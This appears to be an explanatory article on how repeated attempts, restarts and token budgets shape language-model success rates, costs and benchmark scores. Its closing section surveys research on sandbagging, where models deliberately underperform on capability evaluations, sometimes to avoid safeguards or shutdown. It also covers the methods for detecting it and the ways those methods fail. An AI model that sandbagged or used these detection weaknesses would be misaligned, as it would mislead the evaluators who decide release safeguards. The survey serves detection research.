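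*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) tested this explanation on the Pythia models, using 128 mathematics problems, and on several commercial systems, using 159 harmful requests sent many times over. In most cases, the success rates had the predicted shape near zero and the overall failure rate followed a power law. The most informative case is Llama 3 8B, whose success rates lacked that shape and whose failure rate did not follow a power law.

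### One attempt at each problem

Meir and colleagues propose a method called Reset-and-Discard. The model attempts each problem once, drops those it has solved, and repeats with the rest until the budget runs out. The obvious alternative is to keep working on each problem until it is solved, then move to the next.

Suppose there are ten problems. Five need 1 attempt each, two need 2 each, and the other three need 4, 20 and 100, but nobody knows in advance which is which. The table compares the two methods when the problems come in random order.

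| Attempts used | Solved by taking turns | Solved by working to completion (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 21 | 8 | 2.9 |
| 53 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 133 | 10 | 10 |

With 53 attempts, working to completion solves only the problems that happen to come before the hardest one in the list. Taking turns solves all the other problems before the hardest one. Both methods need 133 attempts to solve the whole list, because the order doesn't change how many attempts each problem takes. Reset-and-Discard saves no attempts if every problem must be solved, but it solves the easier problems sooner, which matters when the budget will run out before the list is finished.

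Suppose that a random problem needs more than k attempts with probability k^(−α). If α is below 1, the advantage of taking turns grows with the number of problems. Among n problems, the hardest will need around n^(1/α) attempts, and the few hardest will account for most of the total. Solving n problems to completion therefore takes a number of attempts proportional to n^(1/α), or equivalently, t attempts solve a number of problems proportional to t^α. Solving twice as many problems takes four times as many attempts if α = 0.5, and nearly eight times as many if α = 0.34. If α is above 1, the average number of attempts per problem is finite and the number solved grows in proportion to t, although taking turns is still faster.

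### Why switching after every attempt is best

The formula for a fixed cutoff also covers this case. A run now consists of successive attempts at one randomly chosen problem, and pass@k takes the place of F. If the model moves to a new problem after τ failures, the average number of attempts per solved problem is

[Σ (1 − pass@k), for k from 0 to τ − 1] / pass@τ.

Suppose the model solves half of the problems with probability 0.5 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.01. A first attempt at a random problem succeeds 25.5 percent of the time. The chance falls to 17.4 percent after one failure, 11.0 percent after two and 2.6 percent after five, because each failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard. Moving to a new problem after every attempt takes an average of 3.9 attempts per solved problem. Moving on after five failures takes 6.7, and staying with each problem until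 it is solved takes 51.

Unlike restarting, switching can exploit differences between problems, because each problem has its own success rate p. Meir and colleagues prove that τ = 1 is best for every distribution of success rates. This is because, when p varies between problems, each failure on a problem lowers the chance that the next attempt at it will succeed, so the best next attempt is always at a problem with the fewest failures so far.

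With an endless supply of new problems, the model would never return to an old one, and the number solved would grow in proportion to the attempts. A real list has some finite number N of problems. After n rounds, the model has solved about N × pass@n of them and used about

N × Σ (1 − pass@k), for k from 0 to n − 1

attempts. For 100 problems of the two types above, the first round solves about 25 with 100 attempts, and the second solves 13 with 75. After five rounds and 342 attempts, the model has solved about 51 problems. Nearly all the rest are hard ones that need 100 attempts each on average, so returns diminish here too, but only after most of the easy problems are done.

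The proof assumes that all problems are worth the same and that failed attempts are the only evidence of their difficulty. An issue that is blocking a software release deserves more attempts than its chance of success alone would justify.

### Measured savings

Meir and colleagues recorded up to 100 attempts per problem and simulated both methods by shuffling the records. The table shows the share of problems that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had solved when the number of attempts equaled the number of problems.

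| Problems | Working to completion | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems | 33.6% | 81.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, 500 academic multiple-choice questions | 10.4% | 46.5% |
| HumanEval, 164 problems | 9.3% | 63.7% |

The fourth test used existing records of an older coding agent's 250 attempts at each of 266 software issues from SWE-bench Lite. Taking turns solved 5 percent of the issues in 95 attempts on average, while working to completion took 3,340. For 25 percent, the averages were 922 and 16,165. The savings would be smaller with fewer very hard issues. The estimated α was only 0.12, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval.

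These comparisons overstate the method's practical benefit, because few people would run an agent 250 times on one issue before trying the next. Limiting each visit to a few attempts gives much of the same benefit. On HumanEval, once the total number of attempts reached three times the number of problems, Llama 3.1 8B had solved 84.5 percent of the problems by switching after every attempt, 81.7 percent by switching after every two, and only 31.4 percent by switching after every eight.

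Reasoning models write more on hard problems, so counting attempts understates how much taking turns reduces computation. With gpt-oss-20b on HumanEval, taking turns reduced the output tokens needed by a factor of about two at low reasoning effort and about four at medium effort. On MMLU-Pro, the factor rose from about four to about six. After a few rounds, the remaining problems can also go to a stronger model or a higher effort setting.

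Meir and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B solved more GSM8K problems when each new round left the previous failed answer out of the prompt. After an average of two attempts per problem, it had solved 98.2 percent of the benchmark without the failed answers and 94.2 percent with them. A larger Llama model did about equally well either way.

Taking turns is still better than working to completion when the verifier is imperfect, as long as the verifier's two error rates add up to less than 1, but the measured advantage is much smaller. On GSM8K, Meir and colleagues simulated a verifier that accepted 25 percent of wrong answers and rejected 5 percent of right ones. With an average of one attempt per problem, taking turns solved 77.3 percent of problems and working to completion solved 67.5 percent. The advantage shrinks because a wrongly accepted answer lets a model working to completion move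 on from a hard problem it would otherwise keep attempting. Both methods ended at 90.3 percent, down from 99.0 percent with a perfect verifier, because a problem is not tried again once a wrong answer is accepted.

### What a cap does to the forecast

A heavy tail also makes it hard to estimate from a trial how many attempts a project will need. Suppose again that all success rates between 0 and 1 are equally common, and that someone measures the average number of attempts per solution on 100 problems. There is a 9.5 percent chance that at least one problem needs more than 1,000 attempts, which alone would add more than 10 to the average. A trial without such a problem will make the project seem to need few attempts. A larger trial doesn't fix this, because it is likely to contain even harder problems. The true average is infinite, so the sample average tends to climb as the sample grows.

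A cap on attempts per problem makes the average finite. The table gives the expected total for 100 problems, with one standard deviation.

| Cap per problem | Total attempts | Problems left unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 293 ± 29 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 519 ± 130 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 749 ± 440 | 0.1 |
| None | Infinite average | 0 |

With a cap of 10 attempts per problem, the budget is predictable to within about 10 percent, but the model leaves nine problems unsolved. With a cap of 100, it solves eight of those nine, at about 28 attempts each. With a cap of 1,000, it usually solves the last one too, but at about 260 attempts per problem solved, and the uncertainty in the budget grows to more than half of the total. The right cap depends on how much it is worth to solve a problem after many attempts.

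Limiting the length of a single attempt involves the same trade-off. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, at first stopped a coding agent after 60 turns, which cut off 112 runs. Smékal then repeated those runs with a limit of 120 turns, and 108 completed successfully. The 60-turn limit would also have distorted Smékal's comparison, because it mostly cut off runs with brief instructions, which took more turns.

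### How much a coding agent's cost varies

The cost of a single coding-agent run is easier to predict than the number of attempts a hard problem needs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on eight models from 2025 four times on each of 500 software issues from SWE-bench Verified. On average, the most expensive run of an issue cost about twice as much as the cheapest, although two runs could differ in token count by a factor of up to 30.

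Smékal's data are consistent with this. Smékal ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five of the same benchmark's issues, using 12 versions of the instructions and three effort settings, and repeating each combination 15 times on each issue. Repeats of the same combination typically differed from their average by a factor of 1.34. If the costs are lognormal, about two thirds of runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical amount, and the most expensive of four runs costs about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest. The standard deviation is about 0.3 times the mean, whereas for exponentially distributed costs the two would be equal, and the average cost of the most expensive of four runs would be about eight times that of the cheapest. So there is little reason to restart a run merely because it has become expensive.

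Differences between issues were much larger. In Bai and colleagues' data, the issue that used the most tokens used about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest, averaged over runs and models. Human estimates of difficulty predicted token use poorly. Of the issues that experts expected to take more than an hour, 11 percent used fewer tokens than the average issue rated at under 15 minutes.

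When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each issue by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest to the second cheapest and then leveled off. In the costlier runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens per run on the 100 issues that no model solved than on the 230 that every model solved. For GPT-5 the difference was less than half a million. A cap on such runs could save an operator a lot of money, and would save more with some models than with others.

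### Forecasting the cost of a run

Bai and colleagues also asked each agent to predict its own token use. The agent could inspect the code and run commands, but had to return an estimate instead of a fix. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39. Every model's predictions tended to be too low, especially for input tokens, which make up most of the total because the agent rereads its growing history at every step. GPT-5.2's forecast cost less than 6 percent as much as the task itself, but forecasts by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task.

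A short trial run gives a better forecast. Smékal used four issues to learn how cost depends on the instructions and the effort setting, then made one or more low-effort runs on the fifth issue to find its overall cost level. The table shows how well this predicted the fifth issue's average cost under other instructions and settings.

| Trial runs | Cost of trial | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 161% |
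| 1 | $0.11 | 36% |
| 3 | $0.34 | 29% |
| 10 | $1.13 | 25% |

One trial run removes most of the forecast error, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between issues rather than random variation between runs. More runs average out that variation, but you can't learn from them how much a change of instructions would affect the new issue's cost. Cutting the instructions down to a short user story raised the cost by 13 percent on one issue and 115 percent on another. After one trial run, a budget of 1.9 times the forecast was enough in 90 percent of cases.

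These results come from one model and five issues, four of which it solved in at least 98 percent of runs. On issues like these, the trial run will usually solve the problem whose cost it is meant to predict, so the method is more useful for recurring jobs or for choosing between settings than for a single repair. It also hasn't been tested on the hardest case, an issue on which most runs fail and the total cost depends on how many attempts it takes to succeed.

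### Extrapolating pass@k

Forecasting the number of attempts means estimating pass@k for a k larger than anyone has tried. A common method is to plot pass@k for small k on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) found that such lines often predict success rates above 100 percent. The points on the plot all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and they differ in precision. These values of k may also be too small for the power law to hold. Suppose the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.2. It falls from 100 to 15.3 percent between the first attempt and the tenth, and a straight line through those two points predicts 0.4 percent after 1,000. The true figure is 2.6 percent, because the second term falls much more slowly and eventually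 dominates.

Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that the success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it directly to the number of successes on each problem. If the fitted parameters are α and β, the predicted unsolved share is

B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. Their method also gives the next attempt to a problem with the fewest successes so far. Whether a problem's success rate is 25 or 75 percent hardly affects pass@1,000, but whether it is 0.1 percent or zero matters a great deal. On mathematics, programming and harmful requests, with records of 10,000 attempts per problem as the truth, their predictions were closer than those of earlier methods at almost every budget and value of k. In some cases the squared error was less than a tenth as large.

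The forecast's accuracy depends on the assumed distribution of success rates across problems, because the data alone can't determine that distribution. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each problem and solves half of them. If it has a 50 percent chance on every problem, pass@10 is 99.9 percent, but if it always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, pass@10 is 50 percent. Testing a million more problems once each would not distinguish these cases, but a second attempt at each problem would.

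Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that in general, n attempts per problem determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, where p is the chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. Pass@k depends on powers of p up to p^k, so when k is greater than n, the data are usually consistent with a range of pass@k values, however many problems the test contains. They calculate this range for older Llama 3 models, using public records with 10,000 attempts per problem.

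| Problems and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 attempts each | Range from 64 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 71.3% | 50.3–77.5% | 71.3% |

With 16 attempts per problem, almost any answer can remain possible, while 64 were enough to narrow it to a small range on these four sets. These ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, and a real test of about 128 problems adds sampling error. For the first row, a deliberately cautious 95 percent interval from 16 attempts per problem would typically run from almost zero to 42 percent.

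Singh and Singh also checked the beta method. Fitted to 64 attempts per problem, it overestimated the unsolved share by 33 and 43 percent on the two MATH tests and by 6 percent on CodeContests. On GSM8K it predicted 0.001 percent, about 200 times lower than the best estimate of 0.21 percent. Nearly all of the remaining failures there came from one of the 127 problems, which the model solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. The other 126 were easy, and a smooth curve fitted to them cannot account for such an outlier.

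This is compatible with the good results of Kazdan and colleagues, who measured errors in pass@k itself. Predicting that a model will solve 99.999 percent of problems when it solves 99.8 percent is a tiny error in pass@k, but a serious one for somebody who needs to know how many problems will remain unsolved or how much computation the last one will take.

Reset-and-Discard offers another way to estimate α. If success rates follow a beta distribution, the ratio of problems attempted to problems solved in each round rises along a straight line with slope 1/α. From the first 15 rounds on HumanEval, Meir and colleagues estimated an α of 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, matching the value from all 100 attempts per problem. The estimate takes little compute because solved problems need no further attempts, but it relies on the same kind of assumption. For any fixed number of attempts per problem, Singh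 and Singh construct two smooth distributions that have different values of α but produce identical results.

### Benchmark scores depend on the budget

The same dependence affects published test scores. Suppose that each problem gets a total of B tokens, and that a cold restart follows every c tokens without success. If c divides B evenly and a perfect verifier checks the answers, the expected score on N problems is

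(1/N) × Σᵢ [1 − (1 − Fᵢ(c))^(B/c)],

where Fᵢ is the distribution of completion times on problem i. The score therefore depends on the token budget B, the number of attempts B/c and the restart rule as well as on the model. Changing any of these can reverse a ranking. If one model always solves 60 problems out of 100 and never the rest, while another solves every problem 40 percent of the time, the first leads by 60 to 40 on one attempt and trails by 60 to 78 on three.

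In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports that raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved results on two sets of software tasks by about 25 percent. About 8 percent of its cybersecurity tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. In separate tests on two simulated network attacks, AISI found gains of up to 59 percent between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of a plateau. On a set of medical questions, however, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

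The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is progressing. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the best models had a time horizon at 80 percent reliability of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Across the past year's models, the fitted trend in time horizon was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. A fixed limit reduces the newest models' measured horizons most because they can solve the longest tasks, which need the most tokens. According to AISI, the tokens needed grow as the human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. On one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with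 fewer than 30 million tokens.

Scores also depend on how many answers a model may submit. In McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, six models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one condition, they received feedback on whether each answer was right, and the attempt ended at the first right one. Repeated submissions raised scores on every benchmark, and the feedback helped most on a set of expert-level questions and one of the software benchmarks. Scores with this feedback resemble pass@k with a perfect verifier, so they overstate what a user gets from a single unchecked answer.

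The best way to divide a budget can change with its size. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens per task, choosing the best of several independent attempts solved 80.0 percent of the tasks, while a single agent that revised its code after feedback solved 57.8 percent. With 5,000 tokens, the agent had enough tokens to use the feedback and solved 93.3 percent, while the independent attempts solved 77.8 percent. The test is small, since one task is worth almost 7 percentage points, but the reversal is larger than the variation between repeated runs.

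The ranking can reverse again at much larger budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) studied four agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up a program, with up to 100 million tokens per session. These problems have no final right answer, so the study used Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, to compare the best solutions found at different budgets. A 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of having the better solution.

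Independent attempts provide a natural standard. If one side makes n attempts and the other m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are n to m. The difference in rating is therefore

400 × log₁₀(n/m),

and ten times as many tokens always bring 400 points, whatever the problem. Several agents at first gained more than this from a longer session, because they were building on their earlier work. Their gains then slowed, and when Liu and colleagues pooled the problems, all four agents had fallen below the standard by the largest budgets. Beyond that point, the next tokens are worth more in a new session than in the old one.

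Liu and colleagues used the crossing point to split 100 million tokens on one packing problem into three separate sessions. These beat one long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, which correspond to having the better solution about 82 and 89 percent of the time. This is the clearest sign so far that fresh starts eventually help strong agents, at budgets thousands of times larger than those in most restart experiments. However, the best session length has to be worked out from earlier long runs, and it differed across agents and problems.

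## Can repeated attempts reveal deliberate underperformance?

Benchmark scores depend on the token budget, so a low score may only mean that the budget was too small. It may also mean that the model was sandbagging, which is deliberately performing below one's capability on an evaluation. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) points out that both a model and its developer can have a motive for this.

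When a model is tested for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, a low score is reassuring. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), developers widely use these tests to decide when extra safety measures are necessary. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, could therefore reach the public with too few safeguards.

### What success counts can show

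Suppose a model can solve a problem in 80 percent of attempts when it tries, but holds back at random in 90 percent of attempts. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and at least one of 20 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.92^20 = 0.81. In general, if a is the model's success rate when it tries and h is the chance that it holds back,

pass@k = 1 − [1 − a(1 − h)]^k.

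The formula depends only on the product a(1 − h), so no number of attempts can separate a from h. An honest model that solves the problem 8 percent of the time produces the same counts. Repeated successes show that a model can solve the problem, but not whether its failures were deliberate.

If the model holds back every time, all 20 attempts fail, as they would if it were incapable. Cold restarts don't help, because each attempt starts from the same prompt and model, so whatever made the model hold back is still present. The table extends the comparison to a whole set of problems, with a deliberate and an honest explanation for the same results in each row.

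| Deliberate explanation (able to solve every problem 80% of the time) | Honest explanation | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back at random in 90% of attempts | Solves every problem 8% of the time | 8% | 81% |
| Always holds back on the same 90% of problems | Solves a tenth of the problems 80% of the time and never the rest | 8% | 10% |
| Always holds back | Incapable | 0% | 0% |

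For a decision about releasing a model, its success rate can matter more than whether it deliberately underperformed. If the model solves a dangerous task in 8 percent of attempts, a user who keeps trying and can recognize a right answer will eventually get one.

An evaluator needs 36 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success if the model holds back 90 percent of the time, 373 if it holds back 99 percent of the time, and 3,744 at 99.9 percent. The successes must also be hard to get by luck, or they won't show that the model is hiding an ability. Random guessing on a four-option question produces at least one right answer in 20 attempts 99.7 percent of the time, so pass@20 on such a test can't distinguish hidden ability from guessing.

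### Honest failures that look deliberate

The opposite mistake is to treat a genuine failure as sandbagging. For example, an evaluator who had tested Ministral-3 only with Bulut's smallest token budget might become suspicious on seeing that it succeeds much more often with the largest one.

In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) show how often this could happen even with a generous budget. They gave programming tasks to seven open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and allowed 32,000 tokens per attempt. For several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the attempts used all their tokens on reasoning and never began an answer. Loops appeared in 94 percent of these unfinished attempts, but in only 1 percent of the attempts that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still answered.

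Twist and colleagues then forced the models to stop reasoning and answer after a set number of tokens. With a moderate limit, the average success rate of CodeReason-7B, a small model specialized in programming, rose by almost 20 percentage points. The model had mostly been failing to stop reasoning, but an auditor who knew only that a small change in procedure had raised the score that much might conclude that it had been hiding its ability.

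Repeating the attempts would not have corrected this impression. Twist and colleagues used greedy decoding, so a problem that causes a loop once will usually cause one again. The success rate then stays flat with more attempts, just as it does when a model always deliberately underperforms. Sampling at a higher temperature is a better check because it makes loops rarer.

Transcripts can be misleading too. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 wrong answers to counting tasks. In 434 of them, the number the model gave did not follow from its visible reasoning. In some attempts, the model reached the right number, abandoned it and kept recounting until it ran out of tokens. In others, it reached the right number in its reasoning but did not give it as the answer. On the harder tasks, the median attempt used about 2,100 tokens when it was right, 2,700 when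 it was wrong and 6,400 when it gave no number. Nearly all the attempts that gave no number had reached the token limit.

Evaluators can limit the confusion by reporting unfinished attempts separately. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to weaken it. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its score on LiveCodeBench fell by 43.3 points. The drop would have been 32.0 points if every answer cut off by the limit had been correct, so the limit could account for up to 11.3 points of the apparent loss of skill.

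### Changing the stakes

To separate sandbagging from inability, an evaluator has to change something that should affect only a model that is holding back. The obvious choice is the consequence of a high score. The evaluator keeps the problems, token budget and temperature the same, and has the model attempt each problem several times under each condition.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 16 of 20 attempts when told that high scorers will be used more widely, and in 2 of 20 when told that they will be shut down. If the prompt's wording made no difference, a split at least this uneven in the expected direction would occur about once in 120,000 such experiments. Because every attempt is at the same problem, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. The two prompts should also be alike in length and style, since an irrelevant threat could distract an honest model.

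*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an early experiment of this kind. A model had the goal of advancing mathematical research, and in one condition it also learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. It did worse with this warning than without it, and its chain of thought stated the need to underperform. In another early study, researchers told the model to give wrong answers to certain questions. This shows that a model can hide knowledge on request, but not that it would do so unasked.

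A model may also disbelieve the stated consequences. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) tested this with Kimi K2.6, which they had instructed to pursue a hidden goal. The model answered ordinary data-analysis questions with or without a note saying that a high score would count as evidence of dangerous abilities. It sandbagged on 43 percent of questions with the note and on none without it. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on invented documents that made the note more believable, the rate with the note rose to 96 percent, while the rate without it stayed at zero.

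The plain questions are an essential control because this kind of fine-tuning often damages a model's reasoning, which could lower its scores even without sandbagging. The jump from 43 to 96 percent also means that failing to find sandbagging is weak evidence of honesty, since the model may have held back from sandbagging only because it doubted the note. Kimi was following instructions, however. When Haroen and colleagues looked for models that would hide misbehavior from their overseers without being told to, they found none among the 13 open models they tested.

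A model's stated intentions are a poor substitute for comparing its scores. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that on programming tasks, models wrote in their chains of thought that they would underperform and then produced correct code. Asking a model directly is also unreliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on three and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on six.

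### Scores below chance

Clinical neuropsychologists face a similar problem with patients who may be faking memory loss. They use multiple-choice tests, on which someone who remembers nothing will score at about chance. To score far below that, a person has to recognize the right answers and avoid them.

If someone guesses on n questions with a chance p of being right on each, the probability of x or fewer right answers is

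P(X ≤ x) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), for i from 0 to x,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. On 20 four-option questions, a guesser gets five right on average. The probability of getting at most one right is 2.4 percent, and the probability of getting none right is 0.3 percent.

The 20 answers must come from different questions. A model with a firm misconception can give the same wrong answer in all 20 attempts at one question, which doesn't show that it knows the right one. A set of trick questions or a mistake in the answer key can have the same effect. If the key is shifted by one row, even an excellent model may score no better than chance.

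The test also misses moderate sandbagging. If a model can answer 80 percent of four-option questions and deliberately chooses a wrong option on a share h of them, it scores 0.8 × (1 − h). That score falls below chance, 25 percent, only when h is above 69 percent. A model that guesses when it holds back never falls below chance.

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the test on three small models, with 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. A guesser gets 50 right on average in each subject. After correction for 12 comparisons, a model had to get 29 or fewer right to count as below chance. When Cacioli told the models to underperform deliberately, none of the 12 scores was below chance, and the lowest was 78.

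Two of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, mostly ignored the instruction and gave the same answers as before on 61 to 89 percent of questions. The third, Llama-3-8B, did get worse, but mainly by choosing options E and F much more often. On physics questions where the right answer was E, its accuracy was 33 percentage points higher than when it was not told to underperform.

Some of the small models could avoid right answers. When Cacioli asked for the option least likely to be correct, Qwen's accuracy fell to 2.4 percent in economics and Phi's to 3.0 percent. Neither model applied this method when told only to underperform.

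Larger models behave differently. Gan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer 250 four-option multiple-choice questions at a specified fraction of their ability.

| Requested level | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1.2% | not tested |

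D was the rarest right answer, at 23.7 percent, so a model that chose letters without regard to the questions would be expected to score at least that much. Claude's score of 22.4 percent is lower, but a guesser with a 23.7 percent chance on each question would do as badly about a third of the time. Its score of 1.2 percent is three right answers out of 250, and the probability that such a guesser would do as badly is about 3 × 10^(−25). Claude must have used the right answers to avoid them. It did so because the researchers asked it to, which a reader could not tell from the score alone.

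The test for below-chance scores didn't detect underperformance when the request was more natural. When Gan and colleagues told GPT-5.6 to answer as a beginner student, it scored 32.0 percent, with its answers spread over all four letters. A below-chance score is strong evidence of sandbagging, but an ordinary low score doesn't rule it out.

### Changing the order of the options

Llama-3-8B's preference for E suggests another test, which is to move the answers around. This will change which questions a model gets right if it chooses by position, but it should barely change an honest model's accuracy.

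In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), the same three models answered 2,000 questions with the options in their original order and again with all ten moved by a random number of places. When the models were trying to do well, the new order changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. When told to underperform, Llama-3-8B chose E for 51.2 percent of questions in the original order and 49.9 percent in the new one. In the new order, it was right 72.1 percent of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4.3 percent when it was at A. Without the instruction to underperform, its accuracy was 38.0 percent.

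Cacioli summarized the spread of answers by their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln 10,

where pᵢ is the share of answers at position i. H is 1 if the model uses all ten positions equally and 0 if it always picks the same one. For Llama-3-8B, it fell from 0.972 to 0.681 under the instruction to underperform.

The evidence is less clear for individual questions. The model kept the same letter after the reordering on only 37.3 percent of questions, below the 50 percent that Cacioli had set in advance as proof of choosing by position. Only one of the three models responded to the instruction, and nobody has measured how often an honest model under pressure would show the same drop in entropy.

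Reordering the answer options also makes repeated attempts harder to interpret. If the evaluator tries all ten rotations of a ten-option question, a model that always answers E will be right exactly once, so its pass@10 would be 100 percent even with no knowledge of the subject. The useful result is how accuracy varies with the position of the correct answer, not whether any attempt succeeded.

The questions a model gets wrong can also suggest deliberate underperformance. Gan and colleagues compared their weakened model with a smaller model of similar overall accuracy. On the hardest third of questions, the weakened model answered 41 percent correctly and the smaller model 15 percent, so the weakened model must have missed more of the easier questions. This comparison requires a model that has similar accuracy without deliberately underperforming, which an evaluator may not have.

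### Adding noise to the model

More attempts can't reveal an ability that a model hides every time, but changing the model might. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added small random numbers to a model's weights, the values it learned in training. This noise normally makes a model perform worse. In a model that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, the noise may raise the score by disrupting the underperformance before it damages the underlying ability.

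In one test, each model was scored at about 100 noise levels with five random draws each, and its best score was divided by its score without noise. This ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for honest models and from 1.18 to 10.3 for sandbagging models. Some increase is expected even for honest models, because the best of several hundred scores is partly luck.

In the most realistic experiment, Mistral Large found a developer's note saying it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It solved 20 of 30 grade-school problems, while two noisy versions solved all 30. Luck can't plausibly explain this, because a model with a two-thirds chance on each problem would get a perfect score about once in 190,000 tries. In the control condition, the note said the model would not be deployed if it did *poorly*, so the two notes differed only in which result would prevent deployment.

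A classifier based on the ratio was right 96.2 percent of the time on models it had not seen in training. The experiments contained about as many sandbagging cases as honest ones, and the classifier's flags would be wrong more often if sandbagging were rarer. If one model in 100 sandbags and the classifier is wrong 3.8 percent of the time on both sandbagging and honest models, only about 20 percent of the models it flags will be sandbagging.

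### The auditing games

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested methods for detecting deliberate underperformance in a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models. Two were password-locked, meaning they performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. One of these, Cedar, imitated a weaker model on most tasks, and the other, Oak, held back only on hacking exercises. The other three models did not hold back, but two of them had odd habits such as switching languages.

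The second team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were. After spending 160 hours studying transcripts, varying prompts and measuring the models' internal states, it classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three honest models and judged only Cedar, which was sandbagging, fit for release.

One false alarm came from an ordinary small model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The auditors overestimated its ability because of its apparent size, so when it failed, they gave a 95 percent probability that it was sandbagging.

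Varied prompts caused other false alarms. The auditors tried 16 additional instructions, including Bible verses, and looked for unexpected improvements. Different honest models improved with different prompts, sometimes by more than Cedar did. Chance alone can produce sizable gains in such a search. If a model has a 50 percent chance on each of 100 questions and none of the 16 prompts has any effect, the best prompt will score about 9 points above average. Repeating each test would reduce this error, but the auditors had too many combinations of model, task and prompt to run enough repeats.

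In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. They trained each model many times on one correct solution from a stronger model, then measured its score on the rest of the task. This exposed Cedar, whose scores rose sharply on several tasks. The auditors correctly cleared one honest model but wrongly cleared Oak, because they ran out of time to train it on the hacking exercises. In the end, they judged two of the five models correctly.

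When the researchers later completed that test, Oak improved by about 35 points, although its trigger had raised its score by only 13, so the training must have done more than remove the sandbagging. It also raised the scores of honest models, in one case by 10 points on GPQA's science questions. On tic-tac-toe, most models came close to a perfect score after seeing one game, because the opponent always made the same moves and the models could copy the winning sequence.

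Training on one example removed the underperformance in both sandbagging models, but an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Removing the underperformance may be enough for a decision about release, since the evaluator mainly needs to know what the model can do. Training on one task and testing on another worked for Cedar but not for Oak, so the evaluator needs a correct example of the task being tested. A password-locked model may also be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for reasons of its own.

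After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried noise injection on Cedar and Oak. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they were not, and the two sets of ratios overlapped widely. For models that had only been instructed to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2. Noise may disrupt prompted underperformance more easily than trained underperformance, so the strong results from 2024 probably don't carry over to every form of sandbagging.

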